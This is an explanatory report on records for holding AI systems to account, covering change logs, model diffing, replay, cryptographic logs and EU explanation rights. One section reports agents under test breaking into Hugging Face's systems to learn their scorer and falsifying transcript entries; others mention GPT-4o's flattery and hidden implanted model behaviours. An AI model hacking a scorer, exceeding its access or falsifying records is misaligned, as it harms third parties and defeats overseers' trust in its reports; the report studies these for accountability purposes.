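In version 2, every weight has doubled or halved, but every applicant gets the same score as before, because each unit's value doubles and counts half as much towards the score. In version 3, no weight has moved by more than 0.01, but the applicant's score rises from −0.20 to 0.68 and the lender approves the loan. Someone who judged the two updates by the size of the weight changes would wrongly conclude that version 2 mattered more.

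If an algorithm has twelve weights, a reader can at least recalculate a few scores by hand. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight changes from fine-tuning language models as "not generally interpretable".

A developer can also publish a fingerprint of the weight file, a short code that a standard formula such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The fingerprints of versions 2 and 3 therefore both differ from that of version 1, but they don't show that only version 3 affects applicants.

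Fingerprints are more useful for proving that a file has not changed. If the lender publishes a fingerprint of its weights in March and gives the weights to an auditor in June, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the weights are the same, even though the public never saw them. The auditor still needs other evidence that the lender's servers used this file.

### Grok's published instructions

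In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without anyone asking about it, according to PolitiFact. Later that month, xAI began to publish Grok's written instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and its history.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to Fortune (2025), the new instructions required such claims to be substantiated, and the May instructions had only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on X.

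Because the old instructions were public, outsiders could test what the edits did. The *New York Times* gave Grok the instructions from different dates and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. The news site The Decoder reports that Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May instructions, but took a position under the July ones. A test like this is better evidence of what the edits did than their wording alone, provided the underlying model stays the same. But it cannot recreate the rest of the service as it was in July.

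The log was also incomplete. xAI later blamed the antisemitic posts on instructions that included a sentence about telling it like it is and not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this sentence does not appear in the published history. xAI was copying its instructions to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that it publish them automatically when they go live. With manual copying, an instruction's absence from the log was poor evidence that Grok had never received it.

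Some of Grok's behaviour did not come from its instructions. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison (2025) found in the GitHub record that xAI added a line in mid-July requiring responses to stem from Grok's "independent analysis". A developer acknowledged in a comment in the instructions that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). The log therefore shows when xAI instructed Grok to stop this behaviour, but not what in its training had caused it.

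### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The release note listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. The entry still has the wording that the technology site BGR quoted at the time. Four days later, OpenAI announced in a new entry that it had reversed the update because the model was overly agreeable.

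In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who quoted the passage, called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much more informative. During part of the training, OpenAI scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

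The release note didn't mention the new score, although that was the change outsiders would have benefited most from knowing about. A reader who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding the model for users' approval could have guessed that the model might flatter users, and tested it for flattery.

A more complete log could also have given false reassurance. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, most of OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Even afterwards, when it had the weights, the data and the test results, OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part".

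OpenAI conceded that its release notes had contained too little, and promised to explain known limitations in future. A record of known faults can become important evidence in court, as the error log of the British Post Office's accounting system did. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode lists limitations, such as occasional unintended sounds, but the four notes on updates to standard chat models between February and May 2026 list none. Those four notes describe the changes more concretely than before, for example as fewer phrases like "You'll never believe…", but like X's notes from May 2026, they contain little about causes. On the Sunday night before the withdrawal, OpenAI also changed instructions to reduce the flattery, but the log has no entry for this change.

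Some of the vagueness in change logs comes from the difficulty of describing how a model has changed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that working out how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem.

### Systems that keep learning

Numbered versions make sense only if the system stays the same from one entry to the next, and a recommendation system may not. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that continues to train while people use it. The system stores a separate row of weights for each user, video or other item, and a shared network combines them. About once a minute, it copies the rows that have changed to the live service. It copies the network's weights only once a day because they change more slowly.

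At three in the afternoon, the live model may therefore combine rows from a minute ago with a network from fifteen hours ago. The system's daily backup is of the machines that do the training, so it need not match anything that users encountered. If one of these machines fails, its share of the weights reverts to the previous backup. Liu and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 machines this would happen about every ten days, and the system would lose a day's learning about 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. They consider this acceptable. The rapid updates have a commercial benefit. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, they improved the AUC by 14% to 18% over training in batches.

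A "version" of such a system is really a moment in time. To restore the model as it was at 15:04 on 5 March, an auditor would need a full copy of the live weights from some earlier point and every batch of changes since. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 rows changing in a minute, which comes to about 400 megabytes. Keeping all of these batches would require

400 MB × 1,440 minutes = 576 GB a day.

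That is affordable for a company whose models usually take up several terabytes each. But ByteDance designed its daily backups to recover from failures, not to review past recommendations.

An archive of this kind would let an auditor rerun the model, but nobody could read 1,440 lists of changed weights a day. A log that people could use would instead record the parts that change less often, such as the code, the actions the system counts as success and the update schedule, along with the results of the same tests run every day.

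### Comparing the two models instead of the weights

Researchers have developed ways to find out what an update changed by comparing the old and new versions of a model, which they call model diffing. Some methods compare internal activity and need white-box access to both versions, while others compare only the outputs.

#### Internal features

A crosscoder describes the internal activity of two models using one shared set of features, so any feature that only one model uses stands out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different structures, which is useful because new releases often differ in structure from earlier ones.

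False alarms are a serious problem. The standard crosscoder sorts features into those of the old model, those of the new model and those they share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the apparently clean division between these groups is an artefact of the training formula. A different formula was more robust and identified more features that really were specific to one model. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that false alarms may remain, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents an idea it already had, and these methods cannot tell that apart from a new idea. They advise treating every apparently new feature as a hypothesis.

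Crosscoders can also miss real changes. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a more sensitive variant, existing crosscoders are not good enough at detecting the subtle effects of fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

A simpler comparison worked well on such models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first few words. They translated this difference into words, and exaggerated it inside the fine-tuned model to see what it would write. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the comparison still yielded the word "culinary".

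An AI agent that had these results and could put five questions to both versions of each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models (91%). The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. The agent with the results did less well on details, earning one of the top two grades on a five-grade scale for only 30% of the models.

The method would be much less useful against an owner with something to hide. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, although the mixing sometimes weakened what the model learned. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an auditor could identify the purpose of a typical commercial update.

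#### Behaviour on chosen inputs

An outsider who can use both versions can compare their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar differences and summarised each group in a sentence. The researchers then checked these summaries on 500 new prompts.

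The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method also identified a model that the researchers knew gave risky financial advice, although only 3.4% of the answers contained harmful advice.

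The method developed by Kempf and colleagues failed on a model with a hidden assumption that the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the prompts used, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. The researchers also cannot measure how many differences the method misses when nobody knows the right answer in advance, and they do not consider it ready to serve alone as an audit. An independent group could still run it after every release and publish the results next to the company's own notes, as long as the old version remained available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer compare it with a new model there.

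#### The model's own description

Goel and colleagues trained a model to report its own changes. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of it, each trained to favour a particular topic only after a secret code. One version brought up American basketball whenever a message began with the right digits. Using 4,660 of these versions, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned version name its topic when asked. On the other 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked with a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, but an adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

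*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained adapters to report a model's learned behaviours and found a high rate of false alarms. The adapters tended to report behaviours from their own training that the model did not have, especially with the original model, before any fine-tuning.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the model's fine-tuning data as well. Their adapter detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, including some the earlier method missed, and produced about half as many false reports. But seven is a small sample, and a method that detects only 65% of such behaviours would still find all seven about one time in twenty (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). An outside auditor may also be unable to get the fine-tuning data.

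Because of the false alarms, none of these descriptions can prove that an owner changed a model. A fingerprint can prove a change, and a description can then suggest what to test. The auditor still has to run both versions on inputs where the suspected change should make a difference, so the owner must keep the old weights as well as the log.

### Rules for planned and unplanned changes

In the United States, makers of medical devices generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for significant changes. Under a law passed in 2022, they can ask for permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the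 maker can make those changes without a new application.

The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might allow the maker to retrain it for new scanners if it still detects at least 92% of cases in a fixed set of images. Under that plan, the maker could not release a retrained version that detects 91%, or one that also looks for tumours. This approach is practical for learned models because nobody has to explain the altered weights. But it protects patients only against failures that the tests cover, and most of the tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o had also produced good results.

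The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

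When these duties apply, the lender could retrain its network every month within limits it had set beforehand, but it would need a new assessment if an unplanned update made the system less accurate than the Act requires. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers do the assessment themselves, so the lender would also be the first to judge whether its change was substantial. The American and European rules both require records mainly for regulators, and neither obliges a company to publish a complete, downloadable change log.

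## What records let a reviewer reconstruct a past action?

Complaints usually concern a single decision rather than the whole system that a change log covers. Suppose the applicant whom version 2 of the lender's formula approved on 5 March, with a score of 0.05, then receives a letter of refusal. The action log shows only that the model approved the loan, so a reviewer needs more records to find out what happened.

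| Record | In the credit case | What a reviewer can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2, with a fingerprint of its weights | Whether the missed payment cost 0.35 or 0.70 |
| Exact input | Income 32, debt 12, one missed payment | Whether someone mistyped a figure |
| Retrieved data | Debt figure from a credit agency, 10:13 | Whether the agency's figure was out of date |
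| Settings | Cut-off of zero | Whether 0.05 was enough |
| Output | Score 0.05, approval | What the model contributed |
| Later human steps | Employee overruled the model, 11:40 | Who made the decision |
| Resulting action | Letter of refusal, 6 March | What the applicant experienced |

These records show that an employee refused the loan, so even a perfect explanation of the model would have been irrelevant. If the lender used a language model, the exact input would also include the model's written instructions and every document it retrieved. The log must include copies of those documents, because a web page or customer file may change before anyone complains.

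### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a framework for choosing such records. It draws on English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. For example, a decision-maker has to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court can check much of this without an explanation of the model, using the inputs that developers selected, the training data and the facts entered in the case. Cobbe and colleagues recommend the same kind of record-keeping for private companies, but do not argue that public-law standards should apply to them.

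Their framework divides the process into four stages:

- Commissioning: why the owner wanted the system, which risks it assessed and what it bought from suppliers.
- Model building: how developers collected and prepared the data, and how they trained and tested the model.
- Decision-making: how the owner deployed the system, what happened in each case and what followed from the decision.
- Investigation: who audited the system, what they found and what the owner disclosed.

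At each stage, the owner works out who may later have to answer to whom, and for what, and keeps the records needed for that. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. Even if the lender's manual requires an employee to check every refusal, a reviewer still needs to know whether anyone opened this applicant's file.

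They also warn against recording everything. Storage can be impractical, the records can expose the people they describe, and reviewers may be unable to find what matters. The warning is sensible, but the owner then has to guess in advance which records will matter in a dispute. An incomplete set can also lead a reviewer to the wrong part of the process.

The evidence is often split among several companies. In the credit case, the agency knows where the debt figure came from, a software supplier may hold the training records, a cloud company may hold the server logs, and only the lender knows why its employee intervened. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. They advise buyers to make sure they can audit their suppliers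 or compel them to provide information. The companies also need a common case number and accurate clocks so that a reviewer can be sure the figure the agency sent at 10:13 is the one the model used at 10:14.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's driving system had done. The table follows NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, except for the last row, which comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

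| Seconds before impact | The system's classification of Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
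| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

A reviewer can see from the log alone that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but needs the design documentation to understand why this was dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as stationary after every change except the last, which came 1.2 seconds before impact. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the system treated her as travelling along her lane like other traffic. It tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she was crossing the road.

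By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set, and its design relied on the human operator to take over. The design also delayed planned braking by one second in an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. Video from inside the car and the operator's phone records showed that she was streaming a television show and looked down about six seconds before the crash. NTSB found that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

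The log does not show why the learned part of the system classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, but investigators still found a fault that programmers could correct. Uber later changed the system to take an object's earlier positions into account. The design helped investigators because the system produced named intermediate results, such as "bicycle", and applied written rules to them. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would leave no such record unless its developers added one.

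The NTSB also depended on Uber for the central evidence. Investigators built their timeline from a summary of the data that Uber supplied and a playback of the sensor readings that it provided on request. An Uber manager and a Volvo director belonged to the group that worked on the report. Phone records and Volvo's factory-installed recorders gave investigators evidence from other sources, but they could not use it to confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

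### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on a computer) on a set of cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

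OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had unusually rich evidence in these messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They could follow how a proposal spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

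To study motive, the investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. They found that 97 agents wanted access to or information about the program that scored the test, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This is plausible because many agents had unintentionally received impossible tasks, which had no legitimate solution to steal, and they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack primarily to understand the scorer.

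That conclusion is less certain than the account of who did what. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and found it hard to separate the two main motives. A chain of thought may also leave out what produced an action, so finding little reasoning about hiding from humans is only weak evidence that the agents were not trying to hide.

The records had gaps. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that missing parts of the transcripts reduced their coverage of activity on the board to a little over 90%. They also had to estimate when individual actions happened, and they checked their method against 20 exact times. A large group of agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

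In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also produced false entries that showed them doing one thing when they had done another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed more skilful ones.

Nobody could read over a thousand transcripts in six days when many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators therefore relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only later. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR did not catch it lying but is not confident that it would have.

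OpenAI controlled much of METR's access. It set the dates under investigation, supplied the datasets, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR started with about 80 selected transcripts, asked for more, and revised its report substantially as they arrived. METR also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so it couldn't change a sentence in an agent's reasoning and see whether the agent still joined the attack.

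The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would need training records as well as action logs.

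### Why replay can fail

Running a language model again may not reproduce what it did, even when the model is available. Anyone with a calculator can repeat a decision made with the lender's formula, but a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same text.

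In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the temperature at zero. Horace He reports in the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

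The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such steps. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

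A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was at the time, which neither the user's input nor the visible settings would show.

A failed replay is thus poor evidence that someone falsified the record. In this experiment, a single new run had at most a 7.8% chance of reproducing a given answer word for word. If the log contained one of the eight answers with "New York City", a reviewer who ran the model once would have a 99.2% chance of seeing "Queens" instead. A better test is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and check whether each token was at or near the top of the model's list of likely next tokens. A near-tie where the recorded and replayed answers diverge suggests rounding, while many unlikely tokens suggest a different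 model, input or setting. For a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer can also run the model many times and count how often it refuses.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the cause by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this work in SGLang, another program for running language models.

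Even with the fix, the log has to identify the graphics processor and software version, because a change in either can alter the result. If the temperature is above zero, the log also has to contain the starting value of the random number generator. The owner must have switched the fix on before the disputed decision. If the owner switched it on afterwards, the reviewer's runs will agree with one another but may not match the answer the applicant received.

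### How a reviewer can check that the evidence is genuine

Successful replay shows that a model can produce the recorded output, but the owner could have altered the record or supplied a different model that gives the same result. Cobbe and colleagues call for ways to verify the integrity of records but do not specify any. Cryptography and secure hardware offer several methods.

#### Fingerprints and signed logs

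A published fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that a weight file has not changed. An append-only log extends this to a series of entries by including in each entry the fingerprint of the one before it. If the lender later changes "Refused" to "Approved" in an old entry, that entry's fingerprint changes and the next entry no longer matches. The lender could hide the change by recalculating all the later entries, unless an outsider already holds one of their fingerprints. It therefore has to regularly publish the latest fingerprint or send it to an outsider. In 1995, the company Surety began printing such fingerprints in the *New York Times*. A digital signature on each entry shows whose key signed it, which helps when several companies contribute to a log.

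The lender can prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. A log with 1,048,576 entries needs 20 rounds, so the proof for one entry consists of 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, and requires negligible computation.

The log can't show a decision that the lender never entered. Signed receipts would help, because an applicant whose receipt matches no entry has evidence of the omission. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is true. The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some results before they reached the transcripts, and a signed log would have preserved the false versions.

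#### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can keep a program and its data in a protected area and issue an attestation, a signed statement of what they loaded there. The manufacturer builds the secret signing key into the chip. If the software fingerprints the model's weights as it loads them and includes the fingerprint, input and output in the statement, a reviewer can check that the audited model produced the disputed answer.

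Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. However, the reviewer has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which an owner under investigation may well have.

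#### Proofs that do not reveal the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender show that a particular secret model gives a particular output, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip. The lender's computer turns the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The reviewer's computer checks random combinations of the equations, which would almost certainly detect a false step.

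The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes on a graphics processor, while an ordinary pass takes well under a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took only seconds to check. Such systems also usually round the model's fractions to whole numbers, and the proof covers only the rounded version. A proof for the lender's twelve-weight network would take very little time. For a large language model that writes long answers, the method is more realistic for a few disputed cases than for every request.

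*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) explains how an owner could use such proofs. Before making any decisions, the owner publishes a commitment to its rule, which works like a digital sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the commitment, and the owner can't change the rule later without detection. For each decision, the owner also commits to the input and the result, and proves that the committed rule produces that result from that input.

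The lender would seal version 2 on 3 March. The applicant could then check that the lender had used the right figures on 5 March and that the same rule had produced the score of 0.05. A regulator or court could order the lender to reveal the rule, then examine it. A plain fingerprint would not hide the applicant's data, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all plausible combinations of income, debt and missed payments until one matched. The lender therefore adds a long random number before calculating the commitment.

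The scheme also covers lotteries, such as the American lottery for immigrant visas. The owner has to combine its own random number with one it doesn't control, so that it can't repeat the draw until the people it favours win.

#### What a valid proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues want to establish procedural regularity, meaning that the owner fixed a rule in advance and applied it consistently. Such a rule can still discriminate. Every signature and proof would also be valid if the credit agency had reported a debt of 12 when the true figure was 8.

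These methods also don't show that the lender acted on the verified output when it decided an applicant's case. The lender could log the approved model's outputs but use another model to make its decisions. To rule this out, a reviewer has to compare the log with evidence from outside the system, such as the letters applicants received and the payments from the lender's account.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

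The AI Act will make some of these records compulsory once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help with identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and supervising its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

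Article 12 has no comparable list for credit scoring. A lender might log every score and fault but omit which employee overruled the model, and still argue that it had complied. The article also does not require signatures or published fingerprints.

The system's provider and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the documents that financial law requires. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Someone who learns after eight months that a recruitment system rejected their application may therefore find a full description of the system but no record of their own case.

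Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Act presumes that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, missed their original deadline of April 2025 and that October adopted exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Without a recognised standard, each provider has to decide for itself which events to record.

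## What must be explained to the affected person and the public?

Logs and proofs mainly serve investigators. A person who has just received a refusal needs a shorter explanation, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often entitles them to one. If a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what this phrase means in a case about a phone contract.

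### The refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect a mistake. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not explaining the logic behind its assessment, or at least not giving sufficient reasons why it couldn't.

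The administrative court in Vienna then had to enforce this ruling, and it wanted CK to receive a great deal. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a case note from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what the court had in mind:

- the data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data count the same
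- other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after.

CK could have recalculated her score with the formula and her values. Other people's scores would have let her look for signs that the company treated similar people differently.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the affected person can understand which of their data it used and how. People need this understanding to exercise their GDPR right to contest automated decisions.

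For the same reason, it isn't enough for a company to hand over its formula. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate instead to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the credit example, the lender could write that the applicant would have qualified with 3,000 euros less debt. The lender would also have to say which figures it used, so that the applicant can spot mistakes.

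The judges found that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but their ruling doesn't stop a company from adding one for customers who want to check the arithmetic. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report concludes that companies need not disclose the algorithm "and indeed should not", and the second part of that conclusion goes too far.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data, such as the scores on the Vienna court's list.

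CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone independent will have examined the claim that it must stay secret. Data Protection Report doubts whether every authority has the technical expertise to examine such claims. It also asks how an authority would protect the secret and how a company could appeal before disclosure.

Since honest explanations can give away a short formula, the owners of the most readable models may claim secrecy most often.

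### What a lender with a neural network can truthfully write

The judgment leaves open what a company must provide when even its developers don't fully understand the model. Data Protection Report expects that explaining individual decisions will take time and money, and that the explanations may be only approximate.

For some statements, this is too pessimistic. To the applicant whom its three-unit network refused, the lender could write:

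- We used an income of 32,000 euros, debts of 12,000 euros and one missed payment.
- Your score was −0.2, and we approve scores of zero or above.
- The same version would have approved you with 1,000 euros less debt, or with 4,000 euros more income.

All of this is exactly true, and the lender can verify the last statement by running the network (either change raises the score to 0.1). The lender could do the same for a network with a trillion weights, as long as its input is a few facts about each person. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision can be very hard, but the lender only needs to find one that reverses it.

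The principles are harder to explain. The lender can't truthfully write that a higher income always helps or that missed payments always count against people, because neither is true of this network. An honest letter would have to say that this applicant's missed payment had helped. The word "actually" in the judgment rules out principles that merely sound sensible or that describe a simpler imitation of the model.

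A lender that uses a language model to assess a letter of application has no short list of facts to vary. It can still name the documents and instructions the model received and report test results. For example, it might report that the model refused the application in 83 of 100 runs, and in 81 of 100 after staff removed the applicant's nationality (invented figures). These results are useful evidence about one possible cause, but they don't establish the principle behind the refusal. The model's written reasons don't establish it either, because they may not name what produced the answer.

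The judges did not say whether a company that can't state the principles its model applies has to stop using the model. The Austrian ruling against Dun & Bradstreet suggests that a company has some leeway if it gives good reasons why it can't state them. But if such reasons were always enough, a company could avoid the duty to explain by choosing a less readable model.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

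Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. It is a claim against the deployer (the company or authority that uses the system), not the developer. The table compares it with the GDPR right, using the wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | A computer alone decides | The deployer decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output |
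| Who can ask | The person whose data the company used | An affected person who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Whom they ask | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The deployer |
| What they receive | The data used, and the procedure and principles applied to them | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

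In both cases, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 covers the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, except critical infrastructure. Credit scoring is on the list, but Leaseurope, the association of European leasing companies, points out that systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Someone wrongly blocked by a fraud detector would therefore have no claim under Article 86. Other EU or national laws can add exceptions.

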